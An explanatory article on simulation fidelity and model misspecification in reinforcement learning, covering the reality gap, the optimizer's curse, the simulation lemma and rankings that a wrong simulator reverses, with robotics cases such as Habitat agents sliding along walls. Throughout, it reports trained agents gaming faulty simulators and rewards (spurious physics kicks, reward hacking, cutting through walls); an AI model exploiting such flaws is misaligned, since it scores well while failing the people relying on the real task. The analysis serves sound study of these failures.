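# Simulation fidelity and model misspecification: when a simulator's errors make a training environment misleading

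## What does it mean for a simulator to be wrong?

Simulation fidelity is how closely a computer simulation reproduces what it represents. Model misspecification is a mismatch between a model and the world. Engineers, economists and statisticians have long dealt with both, but they become a different kind of problem when a machine learns its behaviour inside the simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. An agent trained only in a simulator learns what works there, and some of that may work only because the simulator is wrong. Researchers have encountered this problem in robots, simulated economies, trading programs and language-model agents that practise on simulated customers.

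### Training in simulation

Researchers put up with this mainly for speed. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) puts the practice a real robot arm needed to learn one simple skill in one laboratory, such as opening a door or stacking Lego blocks, at two to four hours. The blocks also had to be put back after each attempt, whereas a simulator resets itself. A simulator runs on a physics engine, software that approximates how objects move, collide and push on one another. *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* (Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues) describes training that runs thousands of copies of a scene in parallel. By 2022 researchers could train a four-legged robot's walking policy in minutes this way, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Simulation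 is also cheaper and safer, because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything.

*Slide*, a simulated environment from the Farama Foundation, illustrates the basic terms. A robot arm has to hit a puck so that it slides along a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, here the positions and velocities of the arm and puck. The agent chooses an *action*, here a small movement of the gripper, 25 times a second. The *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. In Slide, the physics engine MuJoCo serves as the transition model, computing the motion in increments of 0.002 seconds. The agent sees an *observation*, here 25 numbers describing the gripper and puck; on a real robot it might be a camera image. The *reward* is 0 at each step when the puck is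 within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from its observations.

Training searches for a policy with a high *value*, the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted:

J(π) = expected sum of γᵗ · rₜ over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter. With γ = 0.98, the horizon is 50 steps, or two seconds, which is also the default length of a Slide episode. A policy that brings the puck inside the 5 cm circle after 20 steps and leaves it there has a value of about −16.6, compared with about −31.8 for a policy that never gets it there.

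### The reality gap and the performance gap

A simulator's transition model will never match the real table exactly. How much that matters depends on what one measures, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, separate two quantities that people often run together. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. It has a part for dynamics and a part for perception:

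dynamics gap = average, over real states s and actions a, of D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) )

perception gap = average, over real states s, of D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) )

T stands for the transition model, O for the model of the sensors, and D for some measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. In words: take the situations that come up in reality, compare the simulated prediction with the real outcome in each, and average the discrepancy. The *performance gap* belongs to a single policy π. It is the difference between that policy's value in the two environments:

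performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The performance gap can be small while the reality gap is large, because most of a simulator's errors may have no effect on the reward of a given policy. Suppose the simulated table has a friction coefficient of 0.10 and the real one 0.20, which is a large error. The target is within the arm's reach this time, 60 cm from the puck. One policy pushes the puck all the way, keeping the gripper behind it and braking so gently that the puck never runs ahead. This takes about 30 steps, for a value of −22.7, and friction hardly affects it, so the policy does equally well on the real table. A second policy strikes the puck and lets it glide. A sliding puck stops after a distance v²/(2μg), where v is its starting speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity, so a strike at just under 1.1 metres a second sends it 60 cm in the simulator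 but only 30 cm in reality. The second policy's value drops from −16.6 in the simulator to −31.8 on the real table.

When the target is out of reach, striking the puck is the only option, and a much smaller error in the friction coefficient is enough to cause a miss. If the real coefficient is 0.11, the puck stops 5.5 cm short, just outside the circle.

Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that a simulator cannot replicate the world exactly and does not need to, provided the policy is robust to the differences. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) provided earlier evidence for this. It described a policy that learned to push objects entirely in a low-fidelity simulator, where the researchers varied the physics during training. The policy then did the task on a real robot without further training.

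Both formulas can mislead, though. The reality gap is an average over the states and actions in the real data, which depend on who or what was in control. Data collected with the escorting policy will contain few fast glides, so the measured gap may be small even for a simulator that would make the striker fail. The survey gives minimising the performance gap as the objective of transfer, but by that standard a motionless arm would be ideal, because it scores −31.8 in both worlds. Engineers want to train in the simulator and maximise value in the real world, which is the objective given in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026).

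### Wrong numbers, wrong equations and noise

If a simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.10 when the true value is 0.11, the error is *parametric*. The equations are right, and an engineer can correct the number by measuring a few glides. An error is *structural* if no choice of numbers would make the model right. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) gives a statistical definition, under which a simulator with adjustable parameters θ is misspecified when no value of θ reproduces the process that generates the real data. That definition covers only structural errors, but "misspecified" is used here for wrong numbers as well.

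Structural errors are harder to notice because tuning can hide them. Suppose the real puck rides on a thin film of air, so its drag grows with its speed, while the simulator has only ordinary friction. The real stopping distance is then proportional to speed, and the simulated one to speed squared. An engineer who calibrates with 60 cm glides will find a friction coefficient that reproduces them perfectly, but it works only for the strike speed used in calibration. At half that speed, the real puck travels 30 cm and the simulated one 15 cm.

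Deng and colleagues argue that most work on moving policies from simulators to robots assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the simulator's errors are parametric. They give an example of an error that no parameter setting can fix. Their simulator treats a NAO, a small two-legged robot, as a point whose position and velocity take four numbers to describe, while the real robot's state takes 30. A NAO standing firmly and one wobbling after a sharp turn can have the same four numbers but need quite different commands, and adjusting the point's mass or speed can't distinguish them. The robot's recent behavior does contain evidence of the wobble, so they add a correction that takes this history into account.

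Random variation is separate from either kind of error. A transition model is a probability distribution, and a real machine can respond differently to the same command. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) plotted the paths of a small wheeled robot under a noise model fitted to motion-capture data, and identical commands led to widely different end points. A simulator that draws its outcomes from the right distribution is correct even if no simulated run matches a real one. It is wrong if its outcomes vary too much, too little or not at all.

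*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995), the paper usually cited for the phrase "reality gap", tested how closely a real robot's behaviour matched its simulation. It was a response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had warned three years earlier that programs that did well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. The researchers evolved neural-network controllers for a two-wheeled robot under 6 cm across, using simulators with no noise, noise at the level they had measured, and double that level. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and marked how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average marks out of ten were 6.2 without noise, 8 with measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. For seeking a light, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. These averages are rough, because each condition had only five runs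 and the researchers gave the marks by eye.

The individual failures show more clearly how controllers relied on the simulator's errors. One controller from the noiseless simulator toured its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, which the real robot could not do. A controller from the double-noise simulator needed the extra jitter to push both its light sensors over a threshold, and on the real robot it mostly twitched from side to side. Extra noise, though sometimes treated as the cautious choice, was therefore another error that a controller could rely on.

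### Where the errors enter

Aljalbout and colleagues call it a misconception to treat the reality gap as a single thing, and they divide it into many smaller gaps. The table below condenses their list, with the symptoms for sensors and the success test taken from *Physical AI*.

| Where the error enters | What the simulator typically gets wrong | A symptom on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Mass, friction or drag is off; the battery never sags | The robot overshoots or undershoots |
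| Contact | Idealised contact points stand in for surfaces that deform, stick and slip | An object slides out of the grip |
| Actuators | Motors deliver the commanded force at once | Fast movements come out jerky or late |
| Sensors | Noise is simple and constant; depth readings have no holes | A correct plan, executed in the wrong place |
| Time steps | The program cuts continuous motion into slices | Small errors pile up over a long task |
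| Other people | Scripted figures with preset reactions | The policy relies on reactions that real people do not have |
| The success test | A check accepts outcomes that would not count in reality | A part reaches the right depth in its socket but does not hold |

Several of these errors are deliberate. Developers use larger time steps and coarser collision shapes to save computing time. Others come from ignorance, or from wear after the robot was measured. The same row can hold either kind of misspecification. For example, a wrong value for motor delay is parametric, while leaving motor delay out of the simulator is structural.

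*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) uses a coarser scheme that works better outside robotics. It sorts the differences between simulator and reality into observation, action, transition and reward gaps, which still make sense for an agent with no motors or cameras. The reward gap should be treated separately because methods for correcting a faulty transition model don't correct a faulty reward.

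### A wrong world or a wrong reward

A simulator can be wrong in its transition model. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly to keep its calculations smooth, and *Physical AI* lists overlaps and spurious impulses among the numerical artefacts that reinforcement learning can exploit. In a version of the puck task with badly chosen settings, the program might separate overlapping bodies with a kick. A policy could then earn a high score by jamming the gripper into the puck so that the kick sends it down the table and it comes to rest on the target. The reward correctly scores the puck's final position, but the transition model is wrong about how the puck moves. On a real table, the puck would stay put when the gripper pressed on it.

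Now make the physics perfect and change the reward. An engineer decides to pay a single bonus the moment the puck comes within 5 cm of the target, and to end the episode there. Discounting makes an early bonus worth more than a late one, so the best policy hits the puck as hard as it can. The puck shoots across the target and off the end of the table, for full marks. (The documented task avoids this loophole. It keeps running and pays at every step, so a puck that crosses the circle at two metres a second picks up one or two good steps out of fifty.)

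Both policies score well for behaviour nobody wants, but a film of the real table would show which fault each one exploits. With the faulty kick, the real puck's path differs from the simulated one. With the faulty bonus, the path and the score both match the simulation, even though the puck ends up on the floor. Aljalbout and colleagues use one reward function for both environments, so a policy that exploits a bad reward equally well in each has a performance gap, as defined above, of zero. A small gap is therefore no evidence that the reward is right, and a better physics engine would not fix a faulty reward.

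In practice the two faults overlap. A simulator knows the puck's exact position and can compute the reward from it, while a real robot has to estimate the position from a camera, so the same formula can give a different reward. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated rewards often rest on information the real system can't access, such as exact collisions. Ibarz and colleagues described robots that planned their movements with a learned model of what the camera would see next. The planner exploited inaccuracies in both the model and the reward.

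### Fidelity and predictivity

The escorting and striking policies also show why closeness to the world is not always the right standard for a simulator. In the simulator with too little friction, striking scores −16.6 and escorting −22.7, so training favors striking. On the real table, striking scores −31.8 and escorting still scores −22.7. The simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order, an error central to model exploitation, which the next section defines. A photorealistic rendering of the table would raise the simulator's fidelity without fixing the order, which only requires correcting the friction coefficient.

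Kadian and colleagues made this distinction explicit. Their thesis is that researchers should judge simulators mainly by *predictivity*: if one method beats another in simulation, how likely is it to do so in reality? They tested nine navigation policies in a real laboratory and in a 3D-scanned copy of it inside Habitat, a photorealistic simulator. With the settings of a 2019 research competition, the correlation between success rates in the two was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The images looked like the room, and the scoreboard carried little information about which robot would arrive. (Later sections take up the cause, and the ways to measure such things.)

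Predictivity also differs from the performance gap. If every policy succeeds 20 percentage points more often in a simulator than in the real world, the simulator ranks the policies perfectly even though each has a sizeable performance gap. Its results can then be used to choose between policies, but not to decide whether the best one is safe to deploy.

Whether lower fidelity can be an advantage is less settled. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment by Truong and others in which navigation policies transferred better after the researchers replaced a simulator's full dynamics with a simpler model of motion, particularly when training time was short. Some of that benefit presumably came from speed, since a faster simulator gives the agent more practice per hour. Deng and colleagues also cite a stronger argument, from Noorani and others, that detailed simulators make policies more likely to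 overfit to the simulator's own dynamics. The navigation result is consistent with that argument, but the extra practice could also explain it.

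## Why does training seek out a simulator's errors?

Anyone who scores several options imperfectly and picks the highest scorer should expect it to be worse than its score suggests, even if the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and warned decision analysts about it. Analysts estimate the value of each course of action, such as different ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, and picking the top option selects for both. Training in a simulator selects in the same way, but among far more options.

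### The optimizer's curse

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. The formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing this average, give about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000. So if 100 policies are equally good, and a simulator misjudges each by the same kind of error with a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking policy will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average.

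Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints these examples and adds a proof that works for any distribution of errors. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then:

winner's estimate − winner's true value

≥ winner's estimate − best option's true value

≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value

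The first step holds because no option's true value is higher than the best option's, and the second holds because no estimate is higher than the winner's. The last line averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and do not affect which option is best. The winner's overestimate must therefore average zero or more.

The curse weakens when the options truly differ in value. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the simulation behind their published figures contained an error. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that the disappointment fades more slowly as Δ grows than they had first printed. With Δ = 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and still overrates the choice by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The average falls to a negligible 0.07 only when the options are three standard deviations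 apart.

This effect is also weaker when options share the same errors. Suppose two equally good options each have an even chance of a score that is too high or too low by a fixed amount, and the option with the higher score wins. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high 75% of the time, because only one of the two scores needs to be too high. If the errors are always the same, the winner's score is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero. The simulator described earlier, which overrates every policy by 20 percentage points, is an extreme case of shared error and gives no policy an advantage.

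Both considerations apply to training, where a learning algorithm mostly compares a policy with slight variants of itself. These policies' true values are close together, which makes the curse worse, but the simulator's errors about them are probably close together too, which makes it milder. The figure of 2.5 points for 100 policies is best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast for any particular simulator.

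Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior estimate. If true values vary as much across options as the errors do, and both are normally distributed, the correction halves each score's distance from the average. This removes the disappointment but leaves the order of the options unchanged unless some scores are less reliable than others. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. For a simulator, that means knowing how wrong it tends to be about different kinds of policy, which engineers can hardly learn without real-world trials.

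### Why search does worse than chance

If training only drew policies at random and kept the best, the curse would grow slowly. Even with ten billion equally good policies, the expected overestimate is only about 6.4 standard deviations. But a learning algorithm doesn't draw policies at random. It changes the current policy in whatever direction raises the simulated value, which one can write as

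J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + E(π)

where E(π) is the simulator's error about policy π. The algorithm has access only to the sum, so it climbs E as readily as it climbs J_real. Early in training much of the available improvement may be real. A policy that misses the puck altogether will do better on any table once it learns to make contact. At the policy that is best in reality, though, J_real has no uphill direction left. Any change that still raises the simulated value does so only because of E, and further training leads away from the best policy.

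Following the slope also finds errors much more efficiently than guessing. In a policy with 10,000 adjustable weights, a small random change to all of them would typically alter E about a hundredth (one over the square root of 10,000) as much as a change of the same size in E's steepest direction. At the real optimum, gradient training follows that steepest direction.

More practice in the simulator doesn't correct this. Averaging over many episodes removes the luck in individual episodes, but E stays the same however often the same policy runs. If jamming the gripper into the puck produces a spurious kick, it does so in every episode. When an agent accidentally presses too hard and the puck jumps towards the target, the agent receives a higher reward, and the learning algorithm makes pressing hard more likely. Later attempts vary the pressure and angle, and the variants with the most useful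 kick receive the highest reward.

The size of the errors matters as well. Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, but nothing makes a simulator's errors follow a normal distribution. A physics engine can be accurate for almost every behaviour and wildly wrong for a few. A random sample of 100 policies would almost certainly miss an artefact that only one policy in a million triggers. A gradient method can reach it if intermediate policies trigger it weakly and earn a little more for doing so. (If they don't, a gradient method may miss it too, since it searches only near the current policy.)

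### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) showed in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that if a model's transition probabilities and rewards are all close enough to the true ones, every policy has nearly the same value in the model as in the true environment. They used this result, called the simulation lemma, to work out how many times an algorithm exploring an unknown environment should try each action before relying on the partial model it builds. The accuracy they required grows stricter as a polynomial in the number of states, the horizon and the largest possible return.

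Later authors restated the lemma with a more convenient measure of error, the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions:

δ = ½ × the sum, over all possible next states, of | T_sim − T_real |

This is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. If a simulated robot never falls over while the real one has a 1% chance of falling at each step, the distance is 0.01. For the lemma, δ is the largest such distance for any state and action. In the version that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) give in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rewritten in terms of δ, every policy π satisfies

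| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ ε_R / (1−γ) + γ · δ · R_max / (1−γ)²

where ε_R is the largest error in the reward and R_max is the largest possible reward. In words, an error in the reward counts once for each step of the effective horizon, while an error in the transition model counts roughly once for each *pair* of steps. The reason for the square is that a wrong transition has consequences. The simulator can make the mistake at any of about 1/(1−γ) steps, and each time, the misplaced probability may earn the wrong reward for about 1/(1−γ) steps afterwards.

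Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward function is correct, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the effective horizon is 100 steps (γ = 0.99). The formula then allows an error of 0.99 × 0.01 × 100², or 99, when the highest possible value is 100. The guarantee therefore rules out almost no possible error, even though the model is 99% right at every step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is too pessimistic. The usual proof adds a fresh 0.01 of misplaced probability at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced all of it, and then it carries on adding. In fact the simulator can only misplace probability that is still in the right place. Lobel and Parr followed the overlap between the two distributions instead. After one step at least 99% of the probability agrees, after two steps at least 99% of that, and after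 t steps at least (1−δ)ᵗ. At step 100 the overlap is still at least 37%. Adding up the possible loss over all steps, with a correct reward function, gives

| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

In the worked case the bound is 100 − 50.25, or 49.75. No smaller bound can hold in general, because Lobel and Parr also give an example that reaches it. To restate that example with the falling robot, suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and once it falls it cannot get up and earns nothing more. The simulated robot never falls, so its value is 100, while the real one has a 1% chance of falling at each step, so its value is 50.25. Lobel and Parr point out that the error acts like a lower discount factor, since the chance of a fall reduces the expected value of future rewards just as discounting does.

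With the distance held at 0.01, the two bounds separate as the horizon grows:

| Effective horizon, and highest possible value | Usual bound on the error | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 10, the usual bound and the tight bound nearly agree. At a horizon of 1,000, the usual bound is ten times the highest possible value, so it is uninformative, but the tight bound isn't very reassuring either.

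These bounds compare one policy's value in two environments. An engineer cares more about how much worse the policy trained in the simulator does than the best policy for the real world. Lobel and Parr split that loss into two errors:

J_real(best) − J_real(trained) ≤ [ J_real(best) − J_sim(best) ] + [ J_sim(trained) − J_real(trained) ]

The inequality holds because training chose the policy with the highest simulated value, so J_sim(trained) is at least J_sim(best). The first bracket is how much the simulator underestimates the value of the best real policy, and the second is how much it overestimates the value of the trained policy. In the worked case each bracket is at most 49.75, so under this bound the loss could still be as large as 99.5 out of 100.

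The lemma also needs the largest error over all states and actions, and nobody can measure that for a real robot. Luo and colleagues give a second version that starts from what an engineer could measure, the average error on data collected under some earlier policy. Its bound has two terms, both multiplied by the square of the horizon. One grows with the average error on the data. The other grows with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and it remains even if the model fits the data perfectly. Training changes the policy, so the guarantee weakens as training proceeds. (People who train inside learned models often keep simulated episodes short for this reason, as a later section explains.)

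### Rankings that contradict each other

A bound on the error in value doesn't say whether the simulator will prefer the wrong policy. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation by ranking. A simulated and a real transition model are *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B such that

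J_sim(A) > J_sim(B) and J_real(B) > J_real(A)

Striking and escorting the puck, which the simulator with too little friction ranked in the wrong order, are such a pair.

The main theorem in the paper shows that even a slightly wrong simulator can't avoid such reversals, apart from two special cases, if the set of policies is rich enough. The set must include at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. In the first special case, one of the models is *trivial*, meaning that every policy has the same value in it, so there is nothing to rank. In the second, the two models are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order, ties included. For any other pair of models, there are two policies that the models rank in opposite orders.

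With a rich set of policies, a simulator either ranks every pair correctly or ranks some pair backwards. Its errors cannot be limited to scoring two policies as equal when one is better in the world, or scoring them differently when they are equally good. Discarding the bad policies does not help, because the theorem still applies to the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, however small. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies.

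The proof can be pictured geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities, and its value is the height of a landscape above that point. The simulator and the world each have their own landscape. A landscape's gradient at a point is the steepest uphill direction there. If the two gradients at a point differ in direction, some step goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other, and the policies at the two ends of that step form an exploiting pair.

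Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. In the simulator, the policy's value rises at a rate of 1 with respect to the first probability and doesn't depend on the second. In the real world, it rises at a rate of 0.8 with respect to the first and 0.6 with respect to the second. Raising the first probability by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.02 therefore increases the policy's value by 0.01 in the simulator but reduces it by 0.004 in the real world.

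To avoid every such step, the gradients would have to point the same way at every policy. The two landscapes would then have the same contour lines, and the two models would rank all policies identically. The proof extends agreement on a small patch of policies to all of them. This works because, in a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function on a small patch determines its behaviour everywhere.

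### The safe horizon

Many reversals will be too small to matter, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues also give a definition with a tolerance ε. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if some pair of policies is reversed and the gap between the two policies exceeds ε in both models. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest total variation distance of δ, they prove that no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

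H(ε, δ) = [ (1+ε) + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. The puck task runs at 25 actions a second, so 11 steps last less than half a second. A horizon of 100 steps with the same tolerance would require a total variation distance of about 0.0001, which means misplacing only 0.01% of the probability.

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. Suppose policy A scores more than ε above policy B in the simulator, but more than ε below it in the world. The simulator's errors about the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so the error for at least one policy is more than ε. If the tight bound rules out errors that large, it rules out the reversal. At a horizon of 11 and a distance of 0.01, the tight bound is exactly 1. A rougher rule is that a horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe, which gives 10 steps here.

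This result is also the best possible without further information. A variant of the robot that can fall, with two possible actions, proves this. In the simulator, one action is safe and the other carries a chance δ of falling at each step, but in reality the risks are swapped. A policy optimized in the simulator therefore always takes the action that is dangerous in reality. With the numbers used before, it scores 100 in the simulator but 50.25 in reality, where always choosing the other action would have scored 100.

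### Exploitation and reward hacking

The ranking definition copies one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a faulty reward. With the transition model held fixed, two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They had already proved that, on rich sets of policies, any two reward functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent are hackable.

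Their proof doesn't apply to transition models. A policy's value is the sum of each reward times how often the policy collects it, after discounting, so doubling every reward doubles the value. A transition probability changes how often the policy visits every later state, and its effect on value is not proportional. Bhamidipaty and colleagues avoid this problem by working directly with the landscapes of value, so a single theorem covers both reward and transition models.

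They also prove that any instance of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. The proof starts with two policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. It defines a new reward for each action in each state: the number of times the policy the simulator ranks higher takes that action there in the real environment, minus the number of times the other policy does. In the real environment, this reward ranks the two policies in the same wrong order as the simulator did. But the reward is constructed for that pair alone and may not reproduce the simulator's ranking of other policies, so the result doesn't mean that an engineer could fix faulty physics by correcting the reward.

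An error in the reward can't always be translated into an error in the transition model. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing the left button and another rewards pressing the right. They rank a policy that always presses left and a policy that always presses right in opposite orders. No error in the transition model could produce that difference, because what happens after a press doesn't affect the reward either policy receives.

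Reward errors and transition-model errors also differ when the list of policies is finite, although Bhamidipaty and colleagues make the difference sound worse than it is. Under mild conditions, there is always an imperfect substitute for the true reward that never reverses its ranking of any two policies. They show that transition models have no such guarantee. In their counterexample, which has two states and three policies, every possible transition model ranks the policies in the same order. An imperfect but harmless model is impossible there only because every model ranks the policies correctly, so none counts as imperfect. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that short lists are dangerous, and the paper leaves open when they are.

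### What the theorems leave open

The inversion theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training ends up on the wrong side of one. In the example with two probabilities, the simulator's steepest direction raises only the first, and each gain of 1 in the simulator along that direction brings a gain of 0.8 in the world. An agent that followed it would improve in the world, even though a reversed pair lies right beside its path. A small step along the simulator's gradient makes the policy worse in the world only when that gradient is more than 90 degrees from the true one. The argument about E explains why this becomes more likely as a policy approaches its real optimum, where the true gradient shrinks and the error's gradient may not. This is only a tendency, and how soon it takes over depends on the simulator.

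The theorem also doesn't give the size of the reversals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed some for small environments with three states and an effective horizon of 10, using policies that vary by a single number. In one pair of models with a total variation distance of 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66. In another, with a smaller distance of 0.64, it was 4.35. The more accurate model was therefore more exploitable, though the guarantee was nearly the same for both, at 8.79 and 8.52. A third model had a distance of 0.14 and ranked these policies perfectly. Exploitability depends on the direction of the errors, which a single number for their size doesn't capture.

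Both the theorem and the safe horizon also assume a finite number of states and actions. Total variation distance suits that setting but works badly for a deterministic physics engine, where each action leads to exactly one next state. If the simulated puck ends up a hundredth of a millimetre from the real one, the two predictions don't overlap and the distance between them is 1, the same as if the pucks were metres apart.

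*On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound that uses physical distance instead. With ε_dyn as the largest error in the predicted next state, it allows an error in value of at most

ε_R / (1−γ) + γ · L_r · (1+L_π) · ε_dyn / [ (1−γ) · (1 − γ · L_f · (1+L_π)) ]

L_f is the most that one step of the dynamics can magnify a small difference in state or action. L_r is the same limit for the reward, and L_π is the limit for the policy's response to the state. The bound holds only if γ · L_f · (1+L_π) is below 1, meaning that small differences die out once discounting is included. This is demanding because an object that stays where it is preserves any error in its position, so L_f is already at least 1. With γ = 0.98, the condition then lets the policy react only slightly to what it observes. The bound fails for the puck task for a second reason too. The reward jumps from −1 to 0 at 5 cm from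 the target, so L_r has no finite value, and because of that jump a friction error of 0.01 could turn a hit into a miss.

The theorem also may not apply to large neural-network policies, because it requires a policy to be able to make every small change to its action probabilities independently. A network that controls a robot from camera images can't do this, since it has far fewer weights than there are possible images. The gradient argument still works for the weights wherever the simulated and real gradients point in different directions. A wrong simulator is unlikely to get all of those directions right, but the theorem doesn't rule it out for such policies.

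Some experiments have looked for exploitation and found little. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model, takes one action and then plans again. The researchers compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a benchmark task in which a controller has to swing up a two-link pendulum, using ten episodes for each of three random seeds. The differences were small, which they attribute to the short planning horizon and perhaps to the constant replanning. This comparison covers only one task, and it can show only that the model didn't overrate the policies that training produced. A model can also do damage by underrating a better policy, which training then passes over. The comparison wouldn't reveal this, because the predicted and actual returns of the chosen policy would still agree.

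## What have simulated robots learned that fails on real ones?

Training can find a simulator's errors in practice, a question the inversion theorem leaves open. Agents trained in Habitat, the simulator that Kadian and colleagues compared with a real laboratory, learned to exploit an error in how it handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, and the agents used this to cut corners through space that no real robot could cross.

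### Sliding along walls

The agent had to reach a point given as a distance and a direction. At each step it could turn 30 degrees, move 25 cm forward or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The researchers also scored each run by *SPL* (success weighted by path length), which is 0 if the run fails. For a successful run, SPL is the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken, capped at 1.

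When an agent touching a wall tried to move forward at an angle into it, Habitat slid the agent along the wall and counted the straight line between its old and new positions as the distance travelled. Near a corner, that line could run through the wall. The agent got round the corner without spending steps on turning, and its recorded path could be shorter than any route that avoided the wall. The real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that make it stop on contact. Sliding was a deliberate feature, also used in several other simulators, because it makes a simulated world easier for people to steer through.

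The researchers set out cardboard obstacles in three layouts in the 6.5-by-10-metre laboratory. They tested each of the nine policies on five routes per layout, running each route three times. The 405 runs on the robot took 40.5 hours, while the same number in the scanned replica took less than a minute. With the competition's settings, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success on the robot varied widely, which led to the correlation of 0.18. When the policies were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 possible pairs were in a different order in simulation than in reality.

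Kadian and colleagues then compared 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of motor noise. The simulator's results best matched the robot's with no sliding and no noise. The correlation for success rose to 0.844, the correlation for SPL rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. These figures probably overstate the match slightly, because the researchers chose the best combination using the same nine policies they then scored it on. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the choice of simulator too.

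The paper also states that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but its averages don't show failure that severe. The three policies trained with sliding had an SPL of between 0.58 and 0.64 on the robot, while the six trained without it ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. Among the three policies that used colour images without measured or estimated depth, the one trained with sliding did best. The policies trained without sliding were also trained with motor noise, and the others weren't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

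The inflated scores are easier to see in the researchers' tests in Gibson, a collection of scanned homes and offices that are more cluttered than the laboratory. Turning sliding off there lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for the policies trained with sliding and 0.17 for the six trained without it. Much of the loss therefore came from the simulation becoming harder for all the policies, and only the extra 0.10 suggests that some had learned to depend on sliding along walls.

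### Perception learned under the wrong physics

Sliding stayed on by default in Habitat, and five years later the same switch turned out to lie behind a promising result. The task this time was to find the place shown in a photograph. A method called FGPrompt had reached 92% success using a small network that learned from reward alone. That nearly matched the 94% of DEBiT, a larger network that its developers had first trained to work out how two camera views relate to each other. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, noticed that FGPrompt's code had sliding switched on and DEBiT's had it switched off. They retrained both kinds of agent under both settings and measured success in simulated buildings:

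| How the agent trained, and how they tested it | Small network | Pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Trained with sliding, trained further without, tested without | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |

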